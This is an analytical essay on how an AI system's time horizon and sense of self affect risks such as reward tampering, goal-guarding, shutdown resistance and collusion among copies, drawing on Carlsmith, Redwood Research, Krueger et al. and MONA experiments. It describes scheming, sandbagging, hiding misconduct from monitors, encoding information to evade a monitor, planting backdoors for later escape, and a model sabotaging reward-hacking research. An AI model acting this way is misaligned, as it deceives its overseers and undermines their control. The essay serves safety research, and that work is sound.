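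Cohen and Hutter explain the argument with an example in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that reports how good the world is. An agent sees this number through a camera, receives it as a reward and chooses actions to maximize that reward. Its past rewards have always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera sees. To find out which it should maximize, the agent can put a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper, so the agent will then work to control what the camera sees.

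The agent can never be completely certain that its camera will go on showing a 1, because an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a person might damage it. More energy can always reduce that risk, so the agent would want all the energy on Earth for a fortress around the camera, and Cohen and Hutter conclude that none would be left for us.

Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* restates the six assumptions behind this conclusion, which are, roughly, that a sufficiently advanced agent:

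1. forms hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment at least as well as a person does;
2. understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on that understanding;
3. has no strong built-in bias against the idea that reward comes from the camera;
4. can test that idea cheaply;
5. can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out, if it has a rich enough choice of actions;
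6. can probably beat a weaker opponent, such as humanity, in any game that it is possible to win.

The argument also relies on an unlisted premise, that the agent plans over the long term. Cohen notes that myopia casts serious doubt on the fourth assumption, because an experiment takes up a larger share of a short horizon. Suppose the agent earns 0.8 points an hour and would lose one hour's points by running the experiment with the paper. It assigns a 50% probability to reward coming from the camera, in which case it could earn 1 point an hour from then on. The expected gain is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 points for each remaining hour. An agent with an 8-hour horizon would lose 0.8 points and expect to gain 0.7, so it would not run the experiment. An agent with a one-year horizon would expect to gain about 876 points.

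The third assumption can also fail. Cohen accepts that an agent that has only ever seen chessboards would probably be strongly biased towards the theory that reward comes from winning at chess, because a theory involving a computer that simulates chess games is much more complicated. Cohen expects such agents to be rare among advanced systems, since useful work mostly involves the real world.

A more basic dispute is whether an advanced agent would try to maximize reward at all. *Reward is not the optimization target* denies that training usually produces such an agent. In reply, Cohen imagines an agent that developers keep putting into new video games, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, the agent has to work out where reward comes from in each game and then pursue it. A critic answered that people manage this by starting with ideas about what counts as success and updating them, but Cohen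 considers this the same strategy. Cohen seems right about the games, but an agent with this skill would not necessarily apply it to its own reward channel when doing something else. Cohen answers that an agent that has found the strategy effective in games would at least consider it elsewhere, and would find that it works there too.

If the argument is sound, it describes a self-indexed goal. Two such agents, each with its own camera, would be rivals because each would want the same energy for its own fortress. But the goal doesn't necessarily include survival. Cohen points out that an agent could set up a helper to secure its reward channel, and that the helper might go on guarding the channel of a computer that someone has already switched off. Ring and Orseau's agent would gain nothing from that, because without its code it can't set the box to 1.

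### Wanting to be the one that does the work

A system can also want influence for itself. Redwood Research describes a "deployment influence-seeker", which wants to be the model that developers put to work. It wants to be selected as an end in itself, whereas a schemer wants this as a way to make paperclips or money later. It will give up reward if that improves its chances of being selected.

A deployment influence-seeker's time horizon is less clear than those of the agents above. According to Redwood Research, influence-seekers generally care about influence on the timescale of whatever selects them, which might be a single training step or might last until a deployment ends. Caring about influence for decades would be more typical of a schemer. So a deployment influence-seeker is long-term only compared with a system that cares about a single conversation. If a deployment lasts six months,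 its horizon is about 4,400 hours, roughly 550 times as long as the 8-hour night above.

That makes it much harder to notice than a system that wants reward now. Suppose a developer credibly offers a model a very high reward for some harmful action. An on-episode reward-seeker will accept, even if it knows the developer will then remove the tendency before deployment. An influence-seeker will refuse, because accepting would mean losing the influence it wants.

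An influence-seeker's horizon may also grow after deployment. Redwood Research suggests this could happen through satiation. Once the system has passed every inspection and its parameters no longer change, it has nearly all the short-term influence it can get. Suppose its goal gives 99% of the weight to influence during this deployment and 1% to influence afterwards. If it can increase the first by at most 0.001 units, but can increase the second by 10 by taking control of the data centre, the weighted gains are about 0.001 and 0.1. The long-term gain is now larger, so it determines what the system does. A 1% weight would have made almost no difference during training, so developers would have had little chance of finding it.

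The influence-seeker's behavior also depends on what it regards as itself. Redwood Research sees some chance that an influence-seeker acting as a monitor would hide another instance's misconduct, because a report would lead developers to withdraw them both. This reasoning makes sense if the influence-seeker wants to keep the model's weights in use. If it cared only about the present instance's work, it would gain by reporting a rival, provided that the developers then withdrew only the rival.

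### Surviving as someone else

Carlsmith considers an alternative to goal-guarding, in which a system intrinsically values "my survival" but tolerates changes to its values. Such a system might want paperclips today and know that training will make it want staples instead. It would still help its later self gain power, because it would see that later self as "me".

This system, which tolerates change, is almost the reverse of Ring and Orseau's survival agent. Both aim to survive, but the survival agent counts as dead if a single character of its code is altered. A system that tolerates change doesn't need to protect its goal from training, so Carlsmith's account of it works even if nothing a model does in training can prevent its goals from changing.

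Carlsmith notes that a schemer that doesn't care about passing on its own goals has less to lose from a low reward in training, because it doesn't mind how the training then changes it. It might therefore be more willing to underperform on purpose or to sabotage safety work early.

### Which self?

A long-term goal for oneself doesn't specify who the self will be next year. There are at least three possible answers for a system that wants to maximize its own reward over the next year.

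If the self is an instance with a memory, the system will try to keep running and to protect its notes. Other instances with the same weights compete with it for computing time, and a fresh copy of the model without the memory would not preserve that self. If the self is the weights, the system can let any one instance end, but it has a reason to resist further training, because that would replace the weights. If the self is the model family, including later versions, further training does not threaten it, and the system has a reason to help its successors. Carlsmith imagines a model that could plant a backdoor in some code so that a model two generations later could escape. A system that identifies with the family would count that escape as its own, while one that identifies with its weights would gain nothing directly from it.

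*The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) reports experiments in which changing a model's idea of itself changed its choices in much this way. Hao and Ho trained five open-weight models on short dialogues about what "I" refers to, with 1,200 dialogues for each idea of the self. One set, for example, said that the model is its weights and ends when no copy of them exists. Hao and Ho filtered out any statement of a preference, intention or value, then gave the models situations with options to choose from. The table shows the average results, in percent, for the three ideas discussed here.

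| What "I" refers to | Says an identical copy is itself | Approves an unneeded copy of itself | Trains its successor as its own continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | <1 | 15 | 4 |
| Running instance | 0 | 24 | 10 |
| Weights | 70 | 53 | 11 |
| Model family | 39 | 42 | 48 |

The weights-trained models mostly accepted a copy as themselves and often approved of making more copies, but few trained their successor, which would have different weights, as a continuation of themselves. The family-trained models did so almost half the time. Training also made the models more willing to copy an unrelated system (from 0% to 29% for weights-trained models and to 13% for instance-trained models), so part of the increase in copying has nothing to do with the self.

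Family-trained models became 17 to 35 percentage points less likely to reject changes to anything other than the family, including the replacement of their goal or their preferences. This is very close to Carlsmith's system, which would survive as someone else. The dialogues described instance-trained models as ending with the running process, even if someone saves its context. Yet these models became 45 percentage points more likely to put accumulated context and memory first when they chose what to carry over to a new deployment. They extended their idea of the self from the instance to its memory without being trained to.

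Hao and Ho also trained models to identify with their goal, so that any system with the same goal counts as "me". This removes the difference between a self-indexed goal and an impersonal one, because a system that helps itself then helps everyone who shares its goal.

These results all come from multiple-choice answers about imaginary situations, after a small amount of training with one random seed. None of the situations required a model to give up something of its own today to benefit itself next year. The experiments therefore give evidence about which things a model includes in its self, or a(i, j) in the formula, but they don't measure its horizon.

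### Why a system would want this in particular

Carlsmith doubts that "my survival" is a likely goal. One of the strongest arguments for expecting schemers is that many different long-term goals would give a system a reason to scheme. Whether it wants paperclips, staples or scientific knowledge, it can get more later by behaving well now. This argument doesn't support a story in which the system must value its own survival, whatever its values become. That story depends on one quite specific goal, so we should want to know why training would produce it.

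Carlsmith offers two possible answers. The first is that people do something similar when they work for their future selves while knowing that their goals will change somewhat. They seem to care about personal identity for its own sake, though few would work for a future self who was going to be a murderer. The second is that some systems may have to pursue an objective while training is still changing their weights within an episode. They might learn to cooperate with their later versions, and this habit might extend to versions with different goals. It would also have to extend beyond the episode, where training applies no direct pressure.

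Carlsmith considers both answers speculative and warns that the first may be anthropomorphic unless the causes of the human habit also apply to AI systems. The objection is weaker if training actively searches for any goal that would motivate scheming, because we should then expect it to find a very specific goal. Even so, Carlsmith worries more about AI systems that have similar values to begin with, and so want the same outcome without any special concern for themselves.

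Hao and Ho's experiments suggest that developers may also accidentally give a model the idea of a self that outlasts a change in its values. Their models became more protective of whatever they had learned to call "I", although no dialogue mentioned wanting to survive. Developers already describe their models' identity in training documents, and an ordinary sentence about belonging to a model family could introduce this idea. Multiple-choice answers are poor evidence, though, of how much a system would sacrifice for that self.

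The objection also applies less strongly to a goal of being selected than to a goal of surviving as someone else, because the first needs less explaining. Redwood Research argues that a wide variety of mechanisms could produce a goal of being selected, because developers keep the models that pass their tests and discard the rest. A schemer might even become an influence-seeker by losing the goal for which it sought influence, since it could do well in training without that part of its reasoning.

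## What training rewards and what it leaves undetermined

Which of the four goal types a system learns depends partly on whether they earn different rewards in training. Developers can select against a goal only if it leads to behaviour that changes the reward, and in many training set-ups all four types lead to the same behaviour. Whether the behaviour differs in a given set-up depends on how the algorithm links each reward to earlier actions.

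### How a policy gradient assigns credit

Developers usually train language models with policy gradients. The model assigns a probability to each possible action and picks one at random according to those probabilities. A grader scores the outcome, and the algorithm adjusts the weights slightly, in proportion to the score, making the chosen action more likely if the score is positive and less likely if it is negative. In GRPO, a common version, the model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm measures each score against the group's average.

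This procedure doesn't require the model to think about reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* describes reward as strengthening whatever computations led to it, which may not have included any thought of reward.

Suppose that when instance A helps instance B, A loses 1 point and B gains 5, and that the model currently helps 20% of the time. Each point of reward raises the log-odds of helping (the logarithm of the odds, another way to write a probability) by 0.8 units if the model helped and lowers them by 0.2 units if it didn't. The rarer action changes the log-odds more, which makes up for its rarity. A loses the point only when it helps, so the average effect of this loss is 0.2 × 0.8 × (−1) = −0.16 units, and helping becomes rarer.

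B's 5 points don't reverse this, even though B runs on the same weights and may help others too, because B has the points whatever it does next. If B then helps someone, the points push towards helping by 5 × 0.8 = 4 units. If it doesn't, they push away from helping by 5 × 0.2 = 1 unit. The average is 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 0. The points make individual updates larger but don't, on average, change how often the model helps. This is true whether B works beside A or starts the next day. Consequences outside the episode therefore don't reinforce the action that caused them.

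### When all four types earn the same reward

Suppose A's actions in an episode can't change anyone else's points or A's own points in later episodes. Those points are then constants in the two-weight formula, so they can't affect A's choices. If the horizon is at least as long as the episode, all four goal types give full weight to A's own points within the episode. They therefore rank A's actions in the same order and earn the same reward.

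Carlsmith imagines a model that developers train to collect gold coins within ten minutes. This training doesn't directly push the model to start or stop caring about coins it could get after that.

The four types earn equal reward only if the system doesn't waste effort on things it can't affect. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem and spends them writing a letter urging the world to solve it within the next century. Training would penalize this. A system with a long-term goal can therefore lose reward even in an isolated episode, but only until it learns to put its effort into the task.

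A model with a long-term goal can also score higher in training. If developers want an assistant to increase a company's long-term profit, they might reward it immediately for actions they expect to do this. Carlsmith suggests that if they judge those actions well enough, the highest-scoring model could be one whose actual goal is long-term profit.

### What interaction penalizes

Training can separate the goal types once an action affects more than its own episode. Suppose, as in the three favours earlier, that each favour reduces current reward by 1 point and gives the beneficiary 5, and that the system doesn't withhold favours to protect its goal. This table shows how much reward each type loses in training.

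| Who could benefit | Near-term self-indexed | Near-term impersonal | Long-term self-indexed | Long-term impersonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody outside the episode | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Another instance, now | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The same instance, in a later episode | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Another instance, in a later episode | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When instances work at the same time and can help one another, training penalizes both impersonal types but doesn't affect the self-indexed types, whether their horizon is one day or fifty years. For example, developers might give a model a separate reward for confessing to any cheating on a task. An instance that cares about reward for all instances might hide a trick that worked so that developers don't stop others from using it. It would then score lower on its confession. An instance that cares only about its own reward would confess, but developers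 couldn't infer its horizon from that.

GRPO scores each response relative to the others in its group. Redwood Research points out that if one response found a way to sabotage the others, training would reinforce the sabotage. In the formula, a(i, j) would then be negative.

When an instance can prepare for its own later episodes, training penalizes both long-term types. A system of either type might tamper with the program that will grade it tomorrow or leave itself notes, which takes effort away from today's task and may break the rules. Training does not penalize a near-term impersonal system in this case, so developers who want to penalize every type except the near-term self-indexed one need both kinds of interaction. The favour in the last row changes both the time and the beneficiary, so training penalizes only the long-term impersonal type for it.

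Developers can also set up such choices on purpose. Carlsmith suggests offering a model fewer coins now in exchange for more later, and training it not to accept. This works best before the model understands that it is in training. After that, a model with a long-term goal might refuse the trade to keep training from changing its goal. A model with a near-term impersonal goal has no such reason to refuse to help other instances, so training that penalizes this help may remove near-term impersonal goals more reliably than long-term ones.

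*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* sketches a training method that targets only an agent's attitudes to time. The agent goes through a series of "mini-episodes" that look the same to it, and developers record how long each one lasts and how well the agent does. They want it to have preferences only between runs of the same length, so that it is neutral about when they shut it down.

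### A prisoner's dilemma against an earlier self

The experiments that Carlsmith cites on investment in later episodes come from Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They use a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here the agent plays each round against its own previous move, with these rewards:

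| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers an agent's reward by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 points per round, and one that always defects gets −1/2. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0, which makes each round its own episode, so an algorithm passes the test if its agents learn to defect.

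Agents trained with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, almost never learned to cooperate. The calculation with A and B predicts this, because the agent gets the extra point whatever it does in the next round.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Each learner's score was its reward in the last round before the replacement. The learners still used REINFORCE with γ at 0, but many now cooperated when the population was large and replacements were frequent. A learner that has been cooperating starts its last round with an extra point, so selection favours it.

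This can happen even with a replacement after every round. If one of five cooperators switches to defecting, it gets 1/2 in the first round while the others get 0, and the algorithm copies it. In the next round, its earlier defection lowers its payoff to −1/2, below the cooperators' payoffs. Krueger and colleagues suggest two mechanisms for this, selection over a longer period and a correlation between a learner's current and earlier actions.

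To test for the correlation alone, they used Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the average reward for each action and usually takes the one with the higher estimate. If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating would earn −1/2. But an agent that tends to repeat its previous move mostly defects after defecting, which earns −1/2, and cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0. Its estimates for the two actions can therefore be equal. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time, typically in about 80–90% of rounds.

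That result required the agent to start with one artificial memory of a bad reward for defecting, and as if it had just cooperated. Without this setup, Q-learning always led to defection. Compared with the population-based result, it is therefore weaker evidence that ordinary training might accidentally reward investment in later episodes.

The test doesn't distinguish between the two limits, because the agent that benefits from cooperation acts later and in a different episode. An agent that defects may be ignoring the next round because it is in the future or because another agent gets the reward.

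Krueger and colleagues also tested "context swapping", in which learners move between copies of the environment after each round, so the extra point arrives after the same delay but goes to a different learner. Cooperation fell to near its level without population-based training, although it still reached 20% with 10 learners and a replacement after every round. This suggests that population-based training mostly favoured investment in a learner's own future. The experiments did not test generosity without delay, where a learner could help another in the same round. Each agent also consists of a single adjustable number, so the results show which behaviour an algorithm reinforces but not what goal a more capable system would learn.

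### The return on one action

Even within an episode, the algorithm may not reinforce every action by the same amount. A basic policy gradient reinforces the action at step t in proportion to its return, the discounted sum of the rewards from that step onwards:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

If an episode has three steps with rewards of 1, 0 and 4, and γ is 1, the returns are 5, 4 and 4. If the model instead gets a single reward of 5 at the end, as is standard for language models, each action's return is 5, the same as the reward for the episode. Redwood Research notes that in that case a system that cares only about the return on its current action behaves exactly like one that cares about reward on the episode, so training can't favour either.

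Many training algorithms limit how much one update can change an action's probability, often to about 20%. Once an action reaches that limit, a higher return doesn't reinforce it any further. Because the limit applies to each action separately, it can create slight conflicts between the actions in an episode.

A system that seeks only the return on its current action, Gₜ, has very narrow self-interest, since it doesn't care about the return on any other action. But it can still care about what happens up to the end of the episode, even if that is a month away, because Gₜ includes every later reward. So a system can be very limited in whose return it cares about without being limited to the near future.

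MONA reduces that horizon to one step. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, replace the return with two terms that both concern the current action:

reward for the action = immediate reward + approval

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, which the overseer must make without seeing the action's results. The agent can therefore learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways the overseer expects to be useful. The full name, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, refers to this combination.

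Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every state and reward from its current step to the end of the episode. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only its current state, immediate reward and approval. It could still gain by misleading the overseer, but not by setting up a trick that increases its reward at a later step.

In each of three experiments, ordinary training taught an agent such a trick and MONA did not. In the coding experiment, the agent wrote tests that all had the same correct output, so they were trivial to pass. A second agent rewrote a loan application before deciding whether to accept it, and learned to encode the applicant's nationality in the new text so that a monitor would miss it. The third agent, in a simple grid world, blocked a camera so that it could score twice.

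Farquhar and colleagues stress that MONA removes the incentive for these tricks but doesn't guarantee that the agent won't use them. For example, if developers have given a model a character that already has a goal, the model may pursue that goal even if training doesn't reward it.

MONA also can't determine which limit a system learns. The next step's reward comes later and belongs to a different action, so a system could ignore it for either reason. MONA doesn't penalize a system that wants every instance to do well at the current step, unless the training tasks let it help another instance at its own expense.

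### What the model starts with

When several goals earn the same reward, the outcome depends heavily on what the model was like before reinforcement learning. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, use an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, to show how training changes a trait that the reward doesn't target. For a trait that we can read off a model's responses, it is:

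ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here T is the average level of the trait, s is how strongly a particular response shows it, and ω is the factor by which an update multiplies that response's probability. Suppose 20% of responses show concern for later instances. If ω averages 1.04 for these responses and 0.99 for the others, their share rises to 20.8%. If ω is 1 for both groups, the share stays at 20%. If no response shows the trait, the update can't spread it.

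A trait that training doesn't target can still spread if it tends to accompany success. Soubki and colleagues rewarded a small language model only for correct answers to multiple-choice arithmetic questions, but each prompt also included a suggested answer. When at least half of the suggestions in training were correct, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. Concern for other instances, or for the distant future, could spread in the same way if it happened to accompany careful work.

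The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar method for predicting the course of real training runs. The method combines how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning with how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. Using measurements from the start of training, it correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common under different reward functions.

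*Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which a system either reasons about reward or goes straight to the task. If reasoning about reward helps, and carries over between tasks at least as well as more specific skills do, then it can become dominant from a smaller starting share when the tasks are more varied. But "reward for me on this task" and "reward for all of us, ever" both work across environments, so variety alone doesn't determine which goal the system learns.

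#### Are unlimited goals simpler?

A goal without a time limit may be simpler, which is one reason to expect a model to start with a wider goal. Carlsmith suggests that the model with five minutes to solve a maths problem might just learn to want the problem solved, and still want this when the five minutes are up. A simpler goal might also leave more of the model's capacity free for the task, and so lead to slightly more reward.

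Even a model that learns a limit may not learn it in calendar time. If an assistant learns to finish each task within 100 clicks, those clicks might take a minute in training but weeks in an office where it has to wait for replies. Carlsmith thinks this makes goals that outlast the episode more likely.

Simplicity is a weaker argument for impersonal goals than for long-term ones. "Get reward" is shorter than "get reward for me", but how simple a goal is depends on what the model already represents. A model that has only ever received one stream of reward may not represent anyone else's, so "this reward" could be its simplest goal, and including other instances' reward would make the goal more complex.

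#### A self wider than the instance

Before reinforcement learning, a model goes through pretraining, where it learns to predict a vast amount of text. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), the model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. The paper describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model used German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. What a model reads about an AI can therefore affect how it behaves in that AI's role.

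The AI safety researchers Anders Woodruff and Alex Mallen argue that a model's training could give it a wide sense of self. People usually write about an AI system by name and in the singular, as if all its instances were one individual, and developers often train a model to have the same character in every conversation. If the model develops this sense of self before most of its reinforcement learning and then starts to seek reward, it may seek reward for everything that shares its weights or its name.

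Some evidence, however, suggests that models don't treat identical copies as themselves by default. Before Hao and Ho taught their five models anything about identity, the models almost never described an identical copy as themselves. They also approved of a plan to replace them with an identical copy only 47% of the time, compared with 58% for an unrelated system. If they had treated all copies as one self, we would expect the copy to be the more acceptable replacement. But a model can still have the goal of getting reward for a copy that it doesn't identify as itself.

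### Training several instances on one task

Woodruff and Mallen expect interaction between instances to narrow a wide self, because instances that work together but earn separate rewards lose out by helping each other. The AI safety researcher Alex Meinke finds this kind of argument plausible but says a common form of training has the opposite effect. An agent may hand parts of its task to copies of itself, called subagents. On a long task, it may also go through context compaction, in which a summary replaces most of its context so that it can keep working. In both cases, the agent does better if it treats other instances as itself. Meinke expects this kind of training is currently much more common than training that sets instances against each other.

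Both practices broaden what a model treats as itself, but in different ways. Cooperating with subagents, which can run at the same time as the main agent, teaches the main agent to value other current instances. Compaction teaches a model to prepare for the instance that continues the task later. A model could learn either of these without the other.

Neither practice necessarily teaches a model to care about anything outside the episode. If one reward covers the whole task, the subagents and the later contexts all belong to the same episode, and a system that cares only about reward on the episode will help them. The model might learn from this to help whoever shares its reward, or to help any copy of itself. Both tendencies get the same reward as long as every copy it meets in training shares its reward.

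Meinke also questions whether pretraining favours self-indexical goals, since text about the world might instead favour goals about things in the world. As mild evidence, Meinke cites a model that sabotaged research into reward hacking, apparently so that future instances could get reward more easily.

### How likely each kind of reward-seeker is

Woodruff and Mallen think that, among systems that want reward for its own sake, training somewhat favours on-episode reward-seekers, which want reward only within the current episode. A system that also wants reward beyond the episode spends time thinking about things that don't raise its score, and may make mistakes that lower it, such as wrongly concluding that training is over.

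A system that cares about other instances' reward also has more reason to act on its goal during training than a system that wants paperclips. The paperclip system can easily wait, because it can't gain any paperclips in training, but the other system can often get another instance some reward straight away by covering for it. Each time it does so, it loses reward of its own, and training weakens the goal. Making it care only about its own reward may take just a small change, because the old and new goals differ only in whose reward counts.

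There are also reasons to expect wider goals to survive. A system that cares about later episodes has a reason to want to be deployed, so it will try to pass developers' tests, while a system that seeks reward only within the current episode has no such reason to hide its goal. The system with the wider goal already pays close attention to how developers grade it, so it has much of the knowledge it needs to protect that goal. Its goal might also spread between instances during deployment, for example through notes they leave for one another.

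Woodruff and Mallen tentatively estimate that a reward-seeking model in the near future has a 55% chance of being an on-episode reward-seeker, a 25% chance of being a beyond-episode reward-seeker that guards its goals, and a 20% chance of being a beyond-episode reward-seeker that doesn't. These estimates don't cover how likely a model is to seek reward at all. Woodruff and Mallen lean towards the on-episode kind mainly because they doubt that these models will be good at guarding their goals and think a model's sense of self is easy to change.

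The estimate divides systems by whether they care about reward outside the episode. A system could care about such reward if it lacked either limit, so that it cared about the more distant future or about copies other than itself. Systems that guard their goals from training must care about what happens after training would change them, so their time horizon must extend at least that far. Systems that don't guard their goals could want reward for every copy but only until tonight, or could want it for years to come but not be capable enough to protect that goal.

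## Which of the two limits each safety argument needs

Arguments about how dangerous an AI system would be often assume that it is, or isn't, myopic. Developers may not know which of the four goal types training has produced, so it matters which types each argument covers. The table below applies when all instances share the same weights, each instance counts only itself as "I", and the other premises of each argument hold.

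| Behaviour | Near-term self-indexed | Near-term impersonal | Long-term self-indexed | Long-term impersonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guards its goal in training | No | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Resists replacement by an equally good copy | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Resists shutdown at a distant date | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sides with its copies because they share a goal | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harms later deployments to help later models | No | No | No | Yes |
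| Hides its goal when developers honestly offer what it wants | No | Sometimes | Usually | Yes |

The table leaves out whether a system is cheap to satisfy, because that depends mostly on a third property.

### Guarding a goal during training

Carlsmith divides the usual argument for goal-guarding into three premises. The first is that a system with a goal that extends beyond the episode will usually promote that goal if systems that share it survive and gain power. The second is that scoring well in training keeps the goal close enough to its present form. The third is that the goal will later have enough power behind it to make the effort worthwhile.

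The second premise is about how training works, so neither limit affects it. Carlsmith doubts its strongest version, in which the goal stops changing altogether once the system tries to score well. In Carlsmith's thought experiment, a trillionaire offers an altruist billions of dollars to stack bricks for a million years while a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to make good stacking more likely. The altruist could stack as well as possible and still end up loving bricks and caring less about giving the money away.

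The other two premises need a long horizon, but not necessarily the same one. The first needs a horizon that extends past the point when an update would change what the system does, and the third needs one that extends to when the system would gain power. Carlsmith describes a model with ten-minute episodes that wants gold coins over the next six months but can't escape for at least a year, so it has no reason to scheme for that escape. It might still protect its goal from change if later training episodes offered enough coins, but it would have less reason to hide the goal once those episodes came.

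The first premise therefore doesn't hold for either near-term type, unless developers can change the system before the period it cares about ends. Carlsmith notes that a system whose goal is limited to the episode may still pretend to be harmless if people would otherwise modify it or shut it down partway through.

The argument fits a long-term impersonal goal best, because the system doesn't have to think of future systems as itself, as long as they work towards the same outcome. With a long-term self-indexed goal, the argument depends on what the system counts as itself. A system that would still count its retrained version as itself has little reason to guard its goal. One that identifies with its exact weights can't protect them by scoring highly, because training also changes the weights when it reinforces successful behaviour.

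### Staying switched on

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the standard argument for self-preservation in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). An agent whose final goal "extends some way into the future" can often make that goal more likely to succeed if it is still around later. It therefore has an instrumental reason to stay around, even if it puts no value on survival itself.

Bostrom's argument for self-preservation requires that the agent's goal have a long enough horizon and that the agent's own presence make a difference to achieving it. He qualifies the second condition by noting that software can copy itself exactly, so preserving one particular implementation may not matter much to a software agent. For such agents, continuity of goals may be a key part of what survival means.

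Later versions of the argument sometimes leave out both conditions. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, summarizes the theory as the view that any goal-driven system benefits from remaining functional. That is true of a system in the middle of its task. But a system whose goal is for tonight's queue of complaints to be empty gains nothing from running tomorrow, and if a copy can empty the queue equally well, the original doesn't need to run tonight either.

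Suppose an instance collects one stamp a day and would run for 100 days if developers didn't intervene. The near-term types count only today's stamps, while the long-term types count the stamps from all 100 days. The self-indexed types count only the stamps that this instance collects, and the impersonal types count everyone's. The table shows how many stamps each type loses under each of four interventions by developers.

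| What developers do | Near-term self-indexed | Near-term impersonal | Long-term self-indexed | Long-term impersonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop it now without a replacement | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Stop it now and run an equally good copy | 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Stop it after ten days without a replacement | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Retrain it to collect coins after ten days | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90 |

Replacing the system with an equally good copy makes up the whole loss from shutdown for the impersonal types and none of it for the self-indexed types, however long their horizons are. Delaying the shutdown by ten days removes the whole loss for the near-term types, whether they care about all stamps or only the ones they collect themselves. A system's attitude to being replaced therefore depends on whether its goal is self-indexed, while its attitude to the shutdown date depends on its horizon.

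All four types lose something if developers stop the instance now without a replacement, so resistance to that event doesn't show whether a system has either limit. This is a problem for existing evidence. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies of self-preservation and finds that both put models in artificial crises and tested only their reaction to an acute threat. Models sometimes reasoned about what was good for the organization rather than for themselves. The review concludes that the evidence can't yet distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler behaviour triggered by the scenario. A better test would separately vary when the instance is stopped and whether it is replaced. If developers announced that they would stop the instance after ten days and run a copy afterwards, only the long-term self-indexed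 type would object.

The copy must also share the original's goal. If the replacement collects coins instead of stamps, the near-term impersonal type loses 1 stamp and the long-term impersonal type loses 100, just as they would with no replacement. A system that objects to an upgrade may therefore be protecting an outcome rather than itself.

An impersonal system may even favor its own shutdown. If stopping one instance frees enough computing power to run two copies, the long-term impersonal type gains 100 stamps. It also loses nothing from a shutdown if there are already more instances than the work requires. For example, if 1,000 instances are competing for 500 stamps a day, developers can stop one without reducing the total. Bostrom's argument then gives no single instance a reason to keep running, although the group still has a reason to keep enough instances running.

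Retraining is more complicated if it improves the system instead of turning it towards coins. If the retrained system would collect two stamps a day, the long-term impersonal type gains 90 stamps. The long-term self-indexed type also gains 90 if it regards the retrained system as itself, but loses 90 if it doesn't. In Hao and Ho's experiments, models that had learned to identify with their weights rejected deletion of those weights in 56% to 87% of responses, depending on the model, but rejected changes to a running instance in at most 28%. Models that had learned to identify with a goal rejected changes to the goal in 29% to 100% of responses, but changes to the weights in at most 17%. The second group is fairly close to what Bostrom expected of software that can copy itself.

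*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that an AI system may not escape by copying its weights to a computer that its developers don't control. If the system's goals are indexical, meaning they are about itself, the copy is a separate agent whose success doesn't matter to the original. A system with long-term impersonal goals has a reason to send out a copy even if the original never leaves, but a system with long-term goals about itself has that reason only if it counts the copy as itself.

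### Copies that side with one another

In the classic picture of a dangerous AI, thousands of instances work together against their developers. This requires that they want the same outcome, that together they can achieve something none could achieve alone, and that the result comes within their time horizon. The self-indexed types fail the first requirement, however long their horizon is.

Redwood Research's idea of "terminal allies" makes the first requirement more precise. If every instance wants paperclips in the distant future, all their actions are allied with one another. A reward-seeker's action is allied only with actions that share its reward. Redwood Research calls an action "perfectly selfish" if it serves only its own return and so has no other ally.

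Allies help one another without a promise or a payment. Selfish systems may still cooperate through trade, but that requires further conditions.

Suppose one instance monitors another, and reporting misconduct gains the monitor 1 point but loses the other instance 5. Both effects happen today, so the horizon makes no difference. Reporting is worth +1 to both self-indexed types and 1 − 5 = −4 to both impersonal types. Redwood Research considers this difference crucial in distinguishing reward-seekers from classic schemers, and finds monitoring by a copy especially promising for that reason, though it doesn't expect such monitoring to come close to eliminating the risk.

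A short horizon limits what impersonal allies can attempt. Instances with near-term impersonal goals might cover for one another today, but they have no reason to join a plan whose benefits come next year. Instances with long-term impersonal goals have reason to do both.

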